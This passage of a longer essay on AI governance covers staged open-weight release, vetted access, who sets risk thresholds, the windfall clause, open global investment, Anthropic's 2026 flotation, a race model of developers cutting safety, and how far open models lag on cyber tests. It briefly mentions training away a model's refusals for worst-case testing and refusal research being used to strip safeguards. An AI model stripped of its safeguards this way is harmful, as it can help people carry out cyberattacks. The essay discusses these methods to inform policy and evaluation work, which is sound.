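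Their example of a staged release is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which went to selected security partners about two weeks before the weights became public. According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote the framework with Zhipu, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. Two weeks may be enough to find and fix some flaws, but it gives thousands of organisations very little time to install the fixes. Zhipu also acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public.

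A more gradual version comes from the American company Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, describes a series of possible stages:

- Trusted defenders use the model on the company's servers.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it there, while the company watches for misuse and can withdraw access. (Thinking Machines runs a service of this kind, called Tinker.)
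- Vetted safety researchers get "white-box" access, which lets them examine the weights and the model's internal activity.
- The public gets monitored access, and eventually, if the evidence supports it, the weights.

Before Thinking Machines released its Inkling models, it ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions that would comply with harmful requests. It found no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The decision to release was relatively easy because Inkling was not at the frontier. The company has not yet said what evidence would justify moving a stronger model from one stage to the next, or what would make it stop.

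The best order for releasing the parts of an AI system depends on which danger is the main concern. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing research papers and the general design first, then offering the model as a service, and releasing the weights last. That makes sense if the main worry is misuse, because papers help a criminal much less than a finished model does. But a developer worried about the race to superintelligence may want to hold back papers on its newest methods until near the end, since they could help rivals build the next model.

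### Vetted access

When a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can give some users more freedom than others, but it then has to assess the users as well as the model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme of this kind for cyber defenders. OpenAI also admits that its standard safeguards can hinder legitimate research, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI first checks their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

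These programmes are much safer than a vetted download, because a company can close an account but can't take back a downloaded file, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA showed. An account may not give researchers what they need, though. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) noted that the offer didn't help people who study AI itself and want the weights and training data.

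Outside evaluators have a similar problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for them, the highest of which could include white-box access and more than 20 working days for testing. White-box methods have been the most useful for finding hidden faults in open models, but as of January 2026 no external evaluators had piloted them on a closed one. According to the paper, companies can already provide the middle level.

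### One model under different rules

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer tests a coding model called Heron on 100 simulated attacks. It has decided in advance that fewer than 25 successes means green, 25 to 50 means yellow and more than 50 means red. Heron normally refuses to help and completes only 4 attacks, which would rate it green. In the worst-case test, after the developer trains away its refusals, it completes 30, which rates it yellow. The best existing open-weight model completes 22 after the same treatment.

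The developer therefore keeps the weights and gives software makers access to Heron for three months. They use it to find flaws, then persuade most of their customers to install patches. When the developer repeats the test on networks with the new patches, Heron completes only 20 attacks, so the developer publishes the weights. The delay made the same model less dangerous, which is what staged release is meant to do.

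Now suppose that hardly anyone installs the patches, but a competitor publishes a model that completes 33 attacks. Heron still completes 30, so it remains yellow under the fixed threshold. But its marginal risk compared with other open models has fallen from eight successful attacks to none, and its developer can argue that withholding it no longer protects anyone. Tse and colleagues ask for both kinds of evidence, so the developer has to judge which matters more. They also recommend periodic reviews of cumulative risk.

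Heron might stay closed under a stricter scheme. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose one tier for learning, another for research and development, and a third for frontier AI, whose weights the public could not download. They rate a system on four scales, which are its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the fields where people use it, and its purpose and safety record, and assign it the highest tier it reaches on any of them. If Heron rates 3 for autonomy because it can act for long periods without supervision, and 2 for everything else, its tier is max(2, 3, 2, 2) = 3, and patching other people's software would not change this.

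These decisions all concern access to the model. If Heron's developer also published a paper explaining how it taught the model to find software flaws, competitors could use the method to train their own models. The developer could then do what Bostrom warned against while still following the rules for weights.

### Who sets the thresholds

Advocates of open development can object that a company will choose thresholds that suit its business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that selective access earns the two labs money and lets them decide which security firms get the best tools. Companies that give weights away are open to the same suspicion. Zhipu helped write a framework that presents Zhipu's own release as good practice, and a developer that wants people to adopt its models has a reason to rate them green.

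Without a common standard, one company's caution may also achieve little. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous in the hands of weapon-makers, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, so the result doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous, but nobody had required DeepSeek to find out whether it was.

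Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national safety institutes, assign the tiers. They think developers can act quickly but lack independent checks, and that legal thresholds have authority but are slow and coarse. An independent body seems the best of the three for deciding on a handful of frontier models. But it would struggle to police everything derived from them, because there are thousands of open models, and testing each one by altering it takes a lot of computing power, as Casper and colleagues point out. Toh and Jain concede that weights will leak, that some countries will allow publication anyway, and that their scheme concentrates capability in fewer hands.

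Even a neutral judge may have trouble telling frontier models apart. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test of practical biological knowledge on which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model. The best models, open and closed, were within five points of the estimated level of human experts. A threshold anywhere in that range would treat models with nearly identical scores very differently.

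Governments can also take over the vetting and apply their own priorities. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the US administration had approved, as Matt O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving out of open politics and into national security. A government that decides partly by classified criteria may keep weapons from criminals, but outsiders can't tell whether it is also favouring its friends.

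### When safety research adds capability

People who favour closed development object instead that safety research can itself make AI more powerful or easier to misuse. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training on human ratings in 2017 partly to make AI do what people want, and it later helped turn text predictors into commercial assistants. Research by Arditi and colleagues on how models refuse requests also helped people strip safeguards from them.

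Defensive training can have the same effect. Zhipu rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's score for building exploits rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent, which the company had not intended. Tests of dangerous abilities can also become targets. Thinking Machines complains that some researchers treat simulated cyberattacks as just another benchmark to improve, and even celebrate the gains.

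Bostrom's condition about spillover covers such cases in principle, but researchers often can't tell in advance how else a finding could be used. In many cases they can still warn others of a danger without explaining how to cause it. A lab that discovers a way around its safeguards can tell other developers at once and publish a general description, but withhold the working attack until they have had time to respond. Security researchers already do this with software flaws. It works less well for open-weight models, whose users may never install the fix.

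## Sharing ownership and profits instead of the technology

Supporters of staged release still assume that the public should eventually get the technology. Some people who accept the common good principle would instead let a developer keep its code and weights private for as long as safety requires, and give the rest of the world a claim on its profits or a say in its decisions.

Sharing ownership and profits instead of the technology appeals to people who worry about misuse, because a share of the profits gives a criminal little ability to do harm. It could also help people who lack the hardware and skills to use open weights, since they would still benefit from the money. But profit shares and votes, unlike a downloaded file, are only worth something while someone honours the agreement.

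### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if they ever make a windfall, defined as an annual profit of roughly 1 percent of world output or more. They found no company that had ever made that much. The companies would sign the contract with a distributor, which would receive the money and pass it on.

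Their illustrative formula works like income tax, with a higher rate on each band of profit. The table applies it to a hypothetical company that earns $3 trillion in a year, which is 2.5 percent of world output in 2026 (roughly $120 trillion).

| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on profit in this band | What the company owes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
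| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% | Nothing, as its profit stops short of this band |

The total is $370.8 billion, about 12 percent of the company's profit. A company that earned $200 billion would owe $0.8 billion. Small early payments like this would let both sides practise and make it harder for a company to later deny having made a binding promise.

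Dividing $370.8 billion equally among everyone alive would give each person about $45. Paying each person the $40,000 a year that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagined would require a far larger world economy, as well as a winner willing to share.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not specify who would distribute the money. They want a body that spends it effectively, answers to outsiders, gives the beneficiaries a voice and keeps the companies' support. Voters might elect some of its managers, for example, or intergovernmental organisations might influence its spending. Somebody would also have to decide whether to divide the money by country or by person. Dividing it by country would give Luxembourg as much as India, while dividing it by person would give Luxembourg about 1/2,000 as much.

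Companies would have strong reasons to look for loopholes, so O'Keefe and colleagues want the contract to cover subsidiaries' profits too. They add that a company couldn't legally empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because the donation would count as a debt.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company would have reason to sign because the promise would please employees, customers and governments, and would cost very little while a windfall was unlikely. In their example, a firm has a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the expected cost today is about $650 million, or 1.6 times what the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They think American courts would let directors make such a promise, because its expected cost is modest and the company gets goodwill in return.

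That estimate depends heavily on the odds. If the firm has a 10 percent chance of owing the same sum starting ten years after it signs, the expected cost is about $170 billion, and the business and legal cases for signing look much weaker. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less likely to sign. Investors in the leading companies are now paying for that prospect, so the cheapest time to sign has probably passed.

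### Whether the clause would make developers more careful

O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether the clause would also make AI safer. It adds the clause to an earlier mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In the model, each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. The "enmity" between firms, *e*, is how bad each considers a rival's safe victory, so at *e* = 0.5 a rival's safe victory is half as bad as a disaster.

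When the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Now suppose that every firm has promised to donate a share *τ* of the prize. Let *d* measure how much the firms dislike seeing the money go to charity, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Losing matters less, because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins, and the enmity falls to

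*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*).

With *τ* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, the enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, so the leader raises its safety to 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.72. The leader gives away half the prize, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.40 to 0.65 because it is much more likely to survive.

This depends on several conditions. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if all competitors sign, which in 2026 would have to include both Chinese and American developers. The firms must also think reasonably well of the causes. In a typical two-firm race, firms benefit from signing a full pledge before anyone knows who is ahead only if *d* is 0.4 or less. The limit rises when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors or they are closer together. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe anyway gains nothing by signing.

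The size of the pledge is perhaps the most demanding condition. Bova and colleagues get their best results when firms promise a large part or even all of the prize. If the leader above promised 12 percent, as in the $3 trillion example, its safety would rise only from 0.40 to 0.44. A clause mild enough for companies to accept might therefore raise a lot of money for charity but do little to slow the race. Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner pays, though they recognise that a firm with such a windfall might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

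### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies would build AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments all over the world. Outsiders could buy a stake beforehand instead of waiting for a company to give them money, as they would under the windfall clause. "Open" refers to who can invest, and the companies could keep their weights private. Bostrom regards the existing industry as a rough approximation of the model. He presents the model as an option to compare with others and says he doesn't have much conviction about it.

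A fuller version would add several things to an ordinary listed company:

- Foreign governments could buy shares even if they were rivals of the host country, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Ideally, charities that serve all of humanity would hold a significant part too.
- The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. To make seizure harder, the company could put some data centres abroad. It could even give a group of countries cryptographic keys, so that its American data centres would stop if too many of those countries withdrew their consent.
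- The board would meet more often than usual and have more resources for internal oversight.
- The host government would set safety standards, and could forbid a product or halt the development of stronger models until the company met them.

A dangerous project would then need the approval of both the company and the government, whereas a government that ran its own project could go ahead alone.

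In the one-company version, the government would help a single firm get far ahead, for instance by restricting competitors' access to advanced chips and letting the firm buy them up. The many-company version is closer to today's industry, and investors could spread their money across all the likely winners. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two. Competition usually brings faster progress and lower prices, but a single leader could pause for safety work without being overtaken. Share ownership matters more under a monopoly, which can keep the gains for its shareholders, whereas competing companies pass much of them to their customers.

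Bostrom accepts that in an astronomically rich future, a single owner who was only slightly generous could provide for everyone. But he thinks a legal stake might reassure people sooner than the hope of future generosity would, and so make them less desperate to get ahead.

### What the inequality figures measure

Anyone can buy shares in principle, but most people can't afford many. Bostrom replies that the likely alternatives are worse, and compares his model with a nationalised American project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.89 for world wealth, and would be about 0.96 for a project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else.

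The Gini coefficient of 0.96 comes from ranking everyone in the world from the smallest stake to the largest and plotting their cumulative share of the project. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so the total stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of people and then rises in a straight line to 100 percent. The region under the graph is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so its area is 0.021. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area, or 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958.

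By the same reasoning, a project owned equally by 11 percent of humanity would have a coefficient of 0.89. The United States, the European Union and Japan together make up about that share. Bostrom's figures are therefore an argument against a purely American project, but not against one owned by a broad alliance.

Even the comparison with an American project depends on the measure. The American project would exclude more people from ownership, but open investment would concentrate more of the ownership at the very top. The richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth, so they would own almost half of the company if people held shares in proportion to their wealth. If Americans, who are about 4.2 percent of humanity, held equal shares in the American project, the 1 percent of humanity with the largest stakes would own about 24 percent of it.

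Wealth isn't a perfect guide to share ownership either. Bostrom estimates that shares are distributed less equally than wealth, with a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. But governments would tax the company and its shareholders, and could spend the money on people who own no shares. Bostrom also thinks it is optimistic to assume that all Americans would have equal influence. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman didn't learn of it while he was vice-president.

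The figures are much less useful for estimating influence than income. Someone with 10 percent of the shares gets 10 percent of the dividends, but may have no power if somebody else has 51 percent of the votes. Many people also invest through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes at the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Bostrom compares these managers to elected politicians, but in an election each voter has one vote, however rich they are. Companies can also give some shares extra votes, and in Bostrom's illustration, founders' shares might carry 1,000 votes each. An estimate of 0.89 therefore gives a rough idea of who might receive the profits, but probably greatly understates how unequally people would share control.

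### Projects run by several governments

Governments could share control more directly by building AGI together. The philosopher Will MacAskill describes one way to do this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He bases it on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built a global satellite network, in which a country's votes reflected how much it invested in the system and used it.

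The founding members in MacAskill's proposal are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, including what values to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders. Members would also agree to stop training frontier models outside the project.

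Countries that stayed out of the project but gave up frontier training would together get 10 percent of the equity. Half of that would be split equally among them and half by population. Suppose the project made a $1 trillion profit and 190 countries qualified. Azerbaijan, the home of the little girl in Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's example, would get about $260 million from the equal split and $60 million from the population split, or a little over $30 per person. Her government would not have to buy any shares to receive this modest sum.

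Others suggest a project like CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments run jointly. Bostrom thinks this might be fairer than an American project and more acceptable to other great powers, but he worries about espionage by staff from all over the world. A summary of his model on LessWrong, a discussion forum, estimates that open global investment could start within months and that either kind of intergovernmental project would take years. (Some of the summary's ratings are its writers' own.)

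| | Open global investment | Intelsat-style project | CERN-style project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Anyone who can buy shares | Nine founding countries, then other countries and companies that invest | Allied governments, or all governments |
| Votes | Holders of voting shares | Governments, in proportion to their equity | Governments jointly (CERN itself gives each member one vote) |
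| Speed | Uses existing companies and laws | Needs a treaty, though a small founding group could agree faster | Needs a treaty and a great deal of public money |
| Security | The company protects the weights, with government help | Founders each hold part of the encrypted weights | International staff make theft harder to prevent |

MacAskill tentatively prefers the international project to private companies, mainly because a monopoly would have more time to deal with dangers. But he worries that the project would be bureaucratic and could concentrate power. Neither kind of intergovernmental project would stop competitors by itself. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by building a rival network with other socialist countries.

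Bostrom also considers property rights more dependable than treaties. In 1944 the United States agreed to continue full atomic cooperation with Britain after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut off America's allies. The American constitution, by contrast, requires the government to compensate owners if it takes their property, and foreign shareholders can sue. This is an advantage for investors who want money, but compensation would have done little for Britain, which wanted the technology and had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

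### Profit-seeking owners and powerful hosts

Most shareholders want a return on their money, however many of them there are, so they could still press a company to cut back on safety testing. Bostrom expects the owners of an AGI company to care about more than dividends, since they have to live in the world it creates. Registering it as a public benefit corporation, which has a public mission in its charter, would also give directors more freedom to sacrifice profit. But he concedes that with many competitors, one company's restraint may leave the market to another.

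A commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that the people who run a company can profit in ways that other shareholders don't, for example by building a superintelligence that favours them. Bostrom replied that government officials and heads of charities abuse their positions too. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers a government project, but it leaves ordinary shareholders no better protected.

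For people too poor to buy shares, Bostrom suggests that governments, religious organisations and charities could invest on their behalf. But the governments of the poorest countries have the least to invest, so somebody would probably have to give them shares. MacAskill's 10 percent would do this, and O'Keefe and colleagues mention a version of the windfall clause in which a company issues shares to a non-profit instead of paying cash.

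The host country might also seize the company once it became valuable enough. Critics doubt that even the United States can credibly promise not to, and China limits foreign investment and has a lot of control over its companies. According to the LessWrong summary, Bostrom points to the strong demand for American bonds as a sign that investors still trust the country's financial commitments. That is some evidence, but a government could gain far more by seizing the first superintelligence than by defaulting on a bond.

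A government could also shut foreigners out without taking their shares. Bostrom expects that a host government might restrict sales of the most capable AI for security reasons, and OpenAI showed how this could begin when it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the US administration had approved. A foreign shareholder might then collect dividends from a model that their own country was not allowed to use. Bostrom's safety framework makes this harder to avoid because it relies on a host government strong enough to stop the company, and the investors in his proposal need that same government to leave the company alone.

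### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 tested how widely a leading AI developer would share its ownership. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that this price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The offering therefore came to roughly 6 percent of the company. Some large investors were already Anthropic's business partners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Google bought about $10 billion of stock and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion.

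Anthropic shared its profits much more widely than its votes. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a single special share, which the seven founders hold through a joint company, carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The public's shares can never carry more than 49.9 percent in total. Anthropic warns in its filing that holders of these public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. A separate trust elects most of the board. About a dozen people therefore hold most of the formal power, and the Gini coefficient for control is almost 1, which is worse than the 0.96 for an American project.

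If public shareholders can't outvote the founders, they can't force the company to put profit ahead of safety. This answers the objection about profit-seeking owners, but it gives up one of the main attractions of open global investment, letting people around the world influence the company through their votes. Bostrom allows for unequal voting rights, although he would ideally spread both votes and profits widely.

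Anthropic did more to share the money. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and the company put about 5 percent of its stock into the Public Benefit Fund. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, and reports that the fund, staff pledges and matching donations from the company could provide $156 billion for philanthropy. The $156 billion alone is about a tenth of the company's value at that price, or $19 for every person alive.

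O'Keefe and colleagues' formula would take a similar share of profit from a company that earned 2 percent of world output. The formula would take nothing from Anthropic now, because the company expects to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The pledges could therefore deliver money much sooner than the clause, but they do not transfer control. Lichtenberg points out that the founders could give away 98 percent of their shares and still keep their say over the controlling vote.

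The flotation also made a few people extremely rich. In the comments on Bostrom's paper, the computer scientist Wei Dai objected that open global investment would legitimise huge fortunes for founders and early investors who, in his view, had made human extinction more likely. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to encourage another AI lab. The company was worth $1 billion at the time, and about 1,500 times as much by the flotation.

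Bostrom replied that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains. Governments could still tax them more heavily, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Each of Anthropic's founders held about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so that tax would not affect them. A much lower threshold would also fit his model, as long as the rate stayed well below 100 percent.

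## Whether openness makes the race more dangerous

Bostrom hopes that shared ownership would make developers less desperate to get ahead of one another. His main worry about openness is that, late in development, it could leave whoever is in front with too small a lead to be careful.

### The option to pause

If every developer has the same algorithms and code, more of them will be close to the front, and the leader can spend less time on safety without being overtaken. In Bostrom's example, part of the method for controlling a superintelligence depends on the details of the system, so engineers can add it only when everything else works. Designing, installing and testing it takes another six months. A company that is a year ahead can do this work and still finish first. If it is only one month ahead, a rival that skips the work can launch five months before it, and the careful company may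 lose its influence over what happens afterward.

A small lead also makes it harder for a developer to accept a safer but weaker system. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far enough ahead could accept this for a while, and might use the time to speed up the safe system or to get worldwide agreement that nobody would launch the unsafe kind. In a close race, using the slower system could mean losing the lead.

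Bostrom expects that in a large enough group of developers, at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the reckless developer might understand the danger but not want to lose the race. A large group also finds it harder to agree to hold back.

Openness may also bring superintelligence sooner, which would leave less time to prepare. Bostrom thinks safety research could fall behind, because researchers are likely to publish much of it anyway, so a general move towards openness would help it less than other AI research. But an earlier superintelligence might also prevent catastrophes from other sources, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. He gives these effects less weight than the closeness of the race, because he doubts that a little more openness would change the speed of progress much.

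### A model of the race

Bova and colleagues' analysis of the windfall clause used the race model from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and then avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. These values determine how careful the leader will be.

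Safety precautions slow a team down, but they also make winning worth more, because a team gains nothing from winning if it destroys the world in the process. *Superintelligence 28* notes that if precautions had only downsides, nobody would take any, even without competition.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower will therefore try to overtake whenever

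*s* − Δ > *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ / *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, or complete safety if Δ / *e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues get the same result.

Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.6. If the leader starts at a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win with a level just under 0.5. Winning is then worth about 0.5 to the follower and losing is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so it cuts its precautions. The leader cuts its own to get back in front, the follower cuts again, and this continues until the leader reaches 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. To win, the follower would then have to go below 0.2, which would be worth less than the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it gets from losing, so it stops. The leader wins with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

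The table shows what happens to these two teams if openness halves the gap, or if an agreement to share the benefits halves the enmity.

| | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Openness halves the gap | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Sharing halves the enmity | 0.30 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 50% |

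Openness might also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust, along with joint projects and common aims. Bostrom also thinks that developers may earn goodwill by committing to openness in a way they can't easily reverse. In the model, openness makes the race more dangerous only if it shrinks the gap by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity. If publishing the code halved the gap but reduced enmity by only a fifth, the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 69 percent. Nobody has measured either effect. A scheme that shares profits and keeps the technology private can reduce enmity without narrowing the gap, so Bostrom is consistent in favouring such schemes while fearing openness near the end of the race.

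### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over many possible races, treating each team's capability as a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners. In their three cases, the teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. The table shows the results of their formulas for *μ* = 2.

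| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous mainly because they narrow the gap between the two leading teams. With *n* teams, the average gap is *μ* / (*n* + 1), so going from two teams to five halves the gap. If openness lets more developers reach the front, it adds to the risk even if none of them is especially reckless.

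A more surprising result is that the danger grows as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell when the race is close, so it can't cut its precautions when doing so would help it most. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

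Openness sometimes lowers the risk instead. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 42 percent when all capabilities are public and 56 percent when each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk slightly when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to the no-information case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. That no longer describes the field well, because companies now publish test results with each new AI system and rivals can try it themselves. The race model therefore gives some support to Bostrom's caution about disclosing capabilities. A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* suggested that a developer could hide the last stages of its work so that rivals didn't make hasty decisions. But Armstrong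 and colleagues warn that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach. Their model also leaves out the possibility that rivals who suspect a secret project may hurry more than they would if they knew the truth.

### What the assumptions leave out

The model's equations do not include openness. Bostrom's claim that openness narrows the gap is plausible, but the model can't be used to test it or estimate how large the effect is.

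The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. Brundage doubted this, and changing the assumption changes the result. If safety reduced performance by only half as much, the leader could choose a safety level of Δ / (0.5 × *e*), twice as high as before. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader could be completely safe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way caution can help a company compete. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious reason to believe that Anthropic's presence makes the industry safer, and he accepts that commercial pressure works against safety. But the example suggests that the tradeoff between safety and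 speed isn't fixed.

Another simplification in the model is that there is only one race, with one winner and one chance of disaster. Real developers release a series of AI systems, and an accident with a weak one can make them more careful with the next. The model also leaves out any harm from the runner-up, even though a criminal could misuse an open-weight system that was far from winning.

In the model, every team has the same enmity towards every other, which is unlikely when some are American and some Chinese. Perhaps most importantly, each team also knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A real developer might think its AI is 95 percent safe when the true figure is 60, and the developer most willing to launch may well be the one that has underestimated the danger most. The model is useful for showing which changes are likely to help or hurt, but its percentages are not forecasts.

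### How far open-weight models lag behind

The estimate that many people quote comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

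The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so it lagged by nearly seven months on this test. In its internal tests, AISI had found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gives the network result less weight because it used fewer of these tests. It also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But GLM-5.2 matched only closed models from before April, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had seen. In July, it was unclear whether open models would match those advances as quickly as earlier ones.

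AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese model matched Anthropic's on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released its model in June, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI concluded that open models had become more capable while their lag behind closed models had stayed about the same. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.3 using a different index of cyber ability.

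For AI capability in general, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in 2026, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap has not narrowed by this broader measure.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. One possible reason is that developers can train their models to do well on tests they have seen. The post also cautions that testers often use outside companies to run the open models, and a poorly run model may score below its real ability.

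A lag of a few months can mean a big difference in what models can do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured models by how long the hacking tasks they can do would take a human. That length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were also about 5.7 months behind closed ones. At that rate, when closed models can do a three-hour task, open ones can do a task of about an hour and a half.

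### Whether closed rivals are further apart

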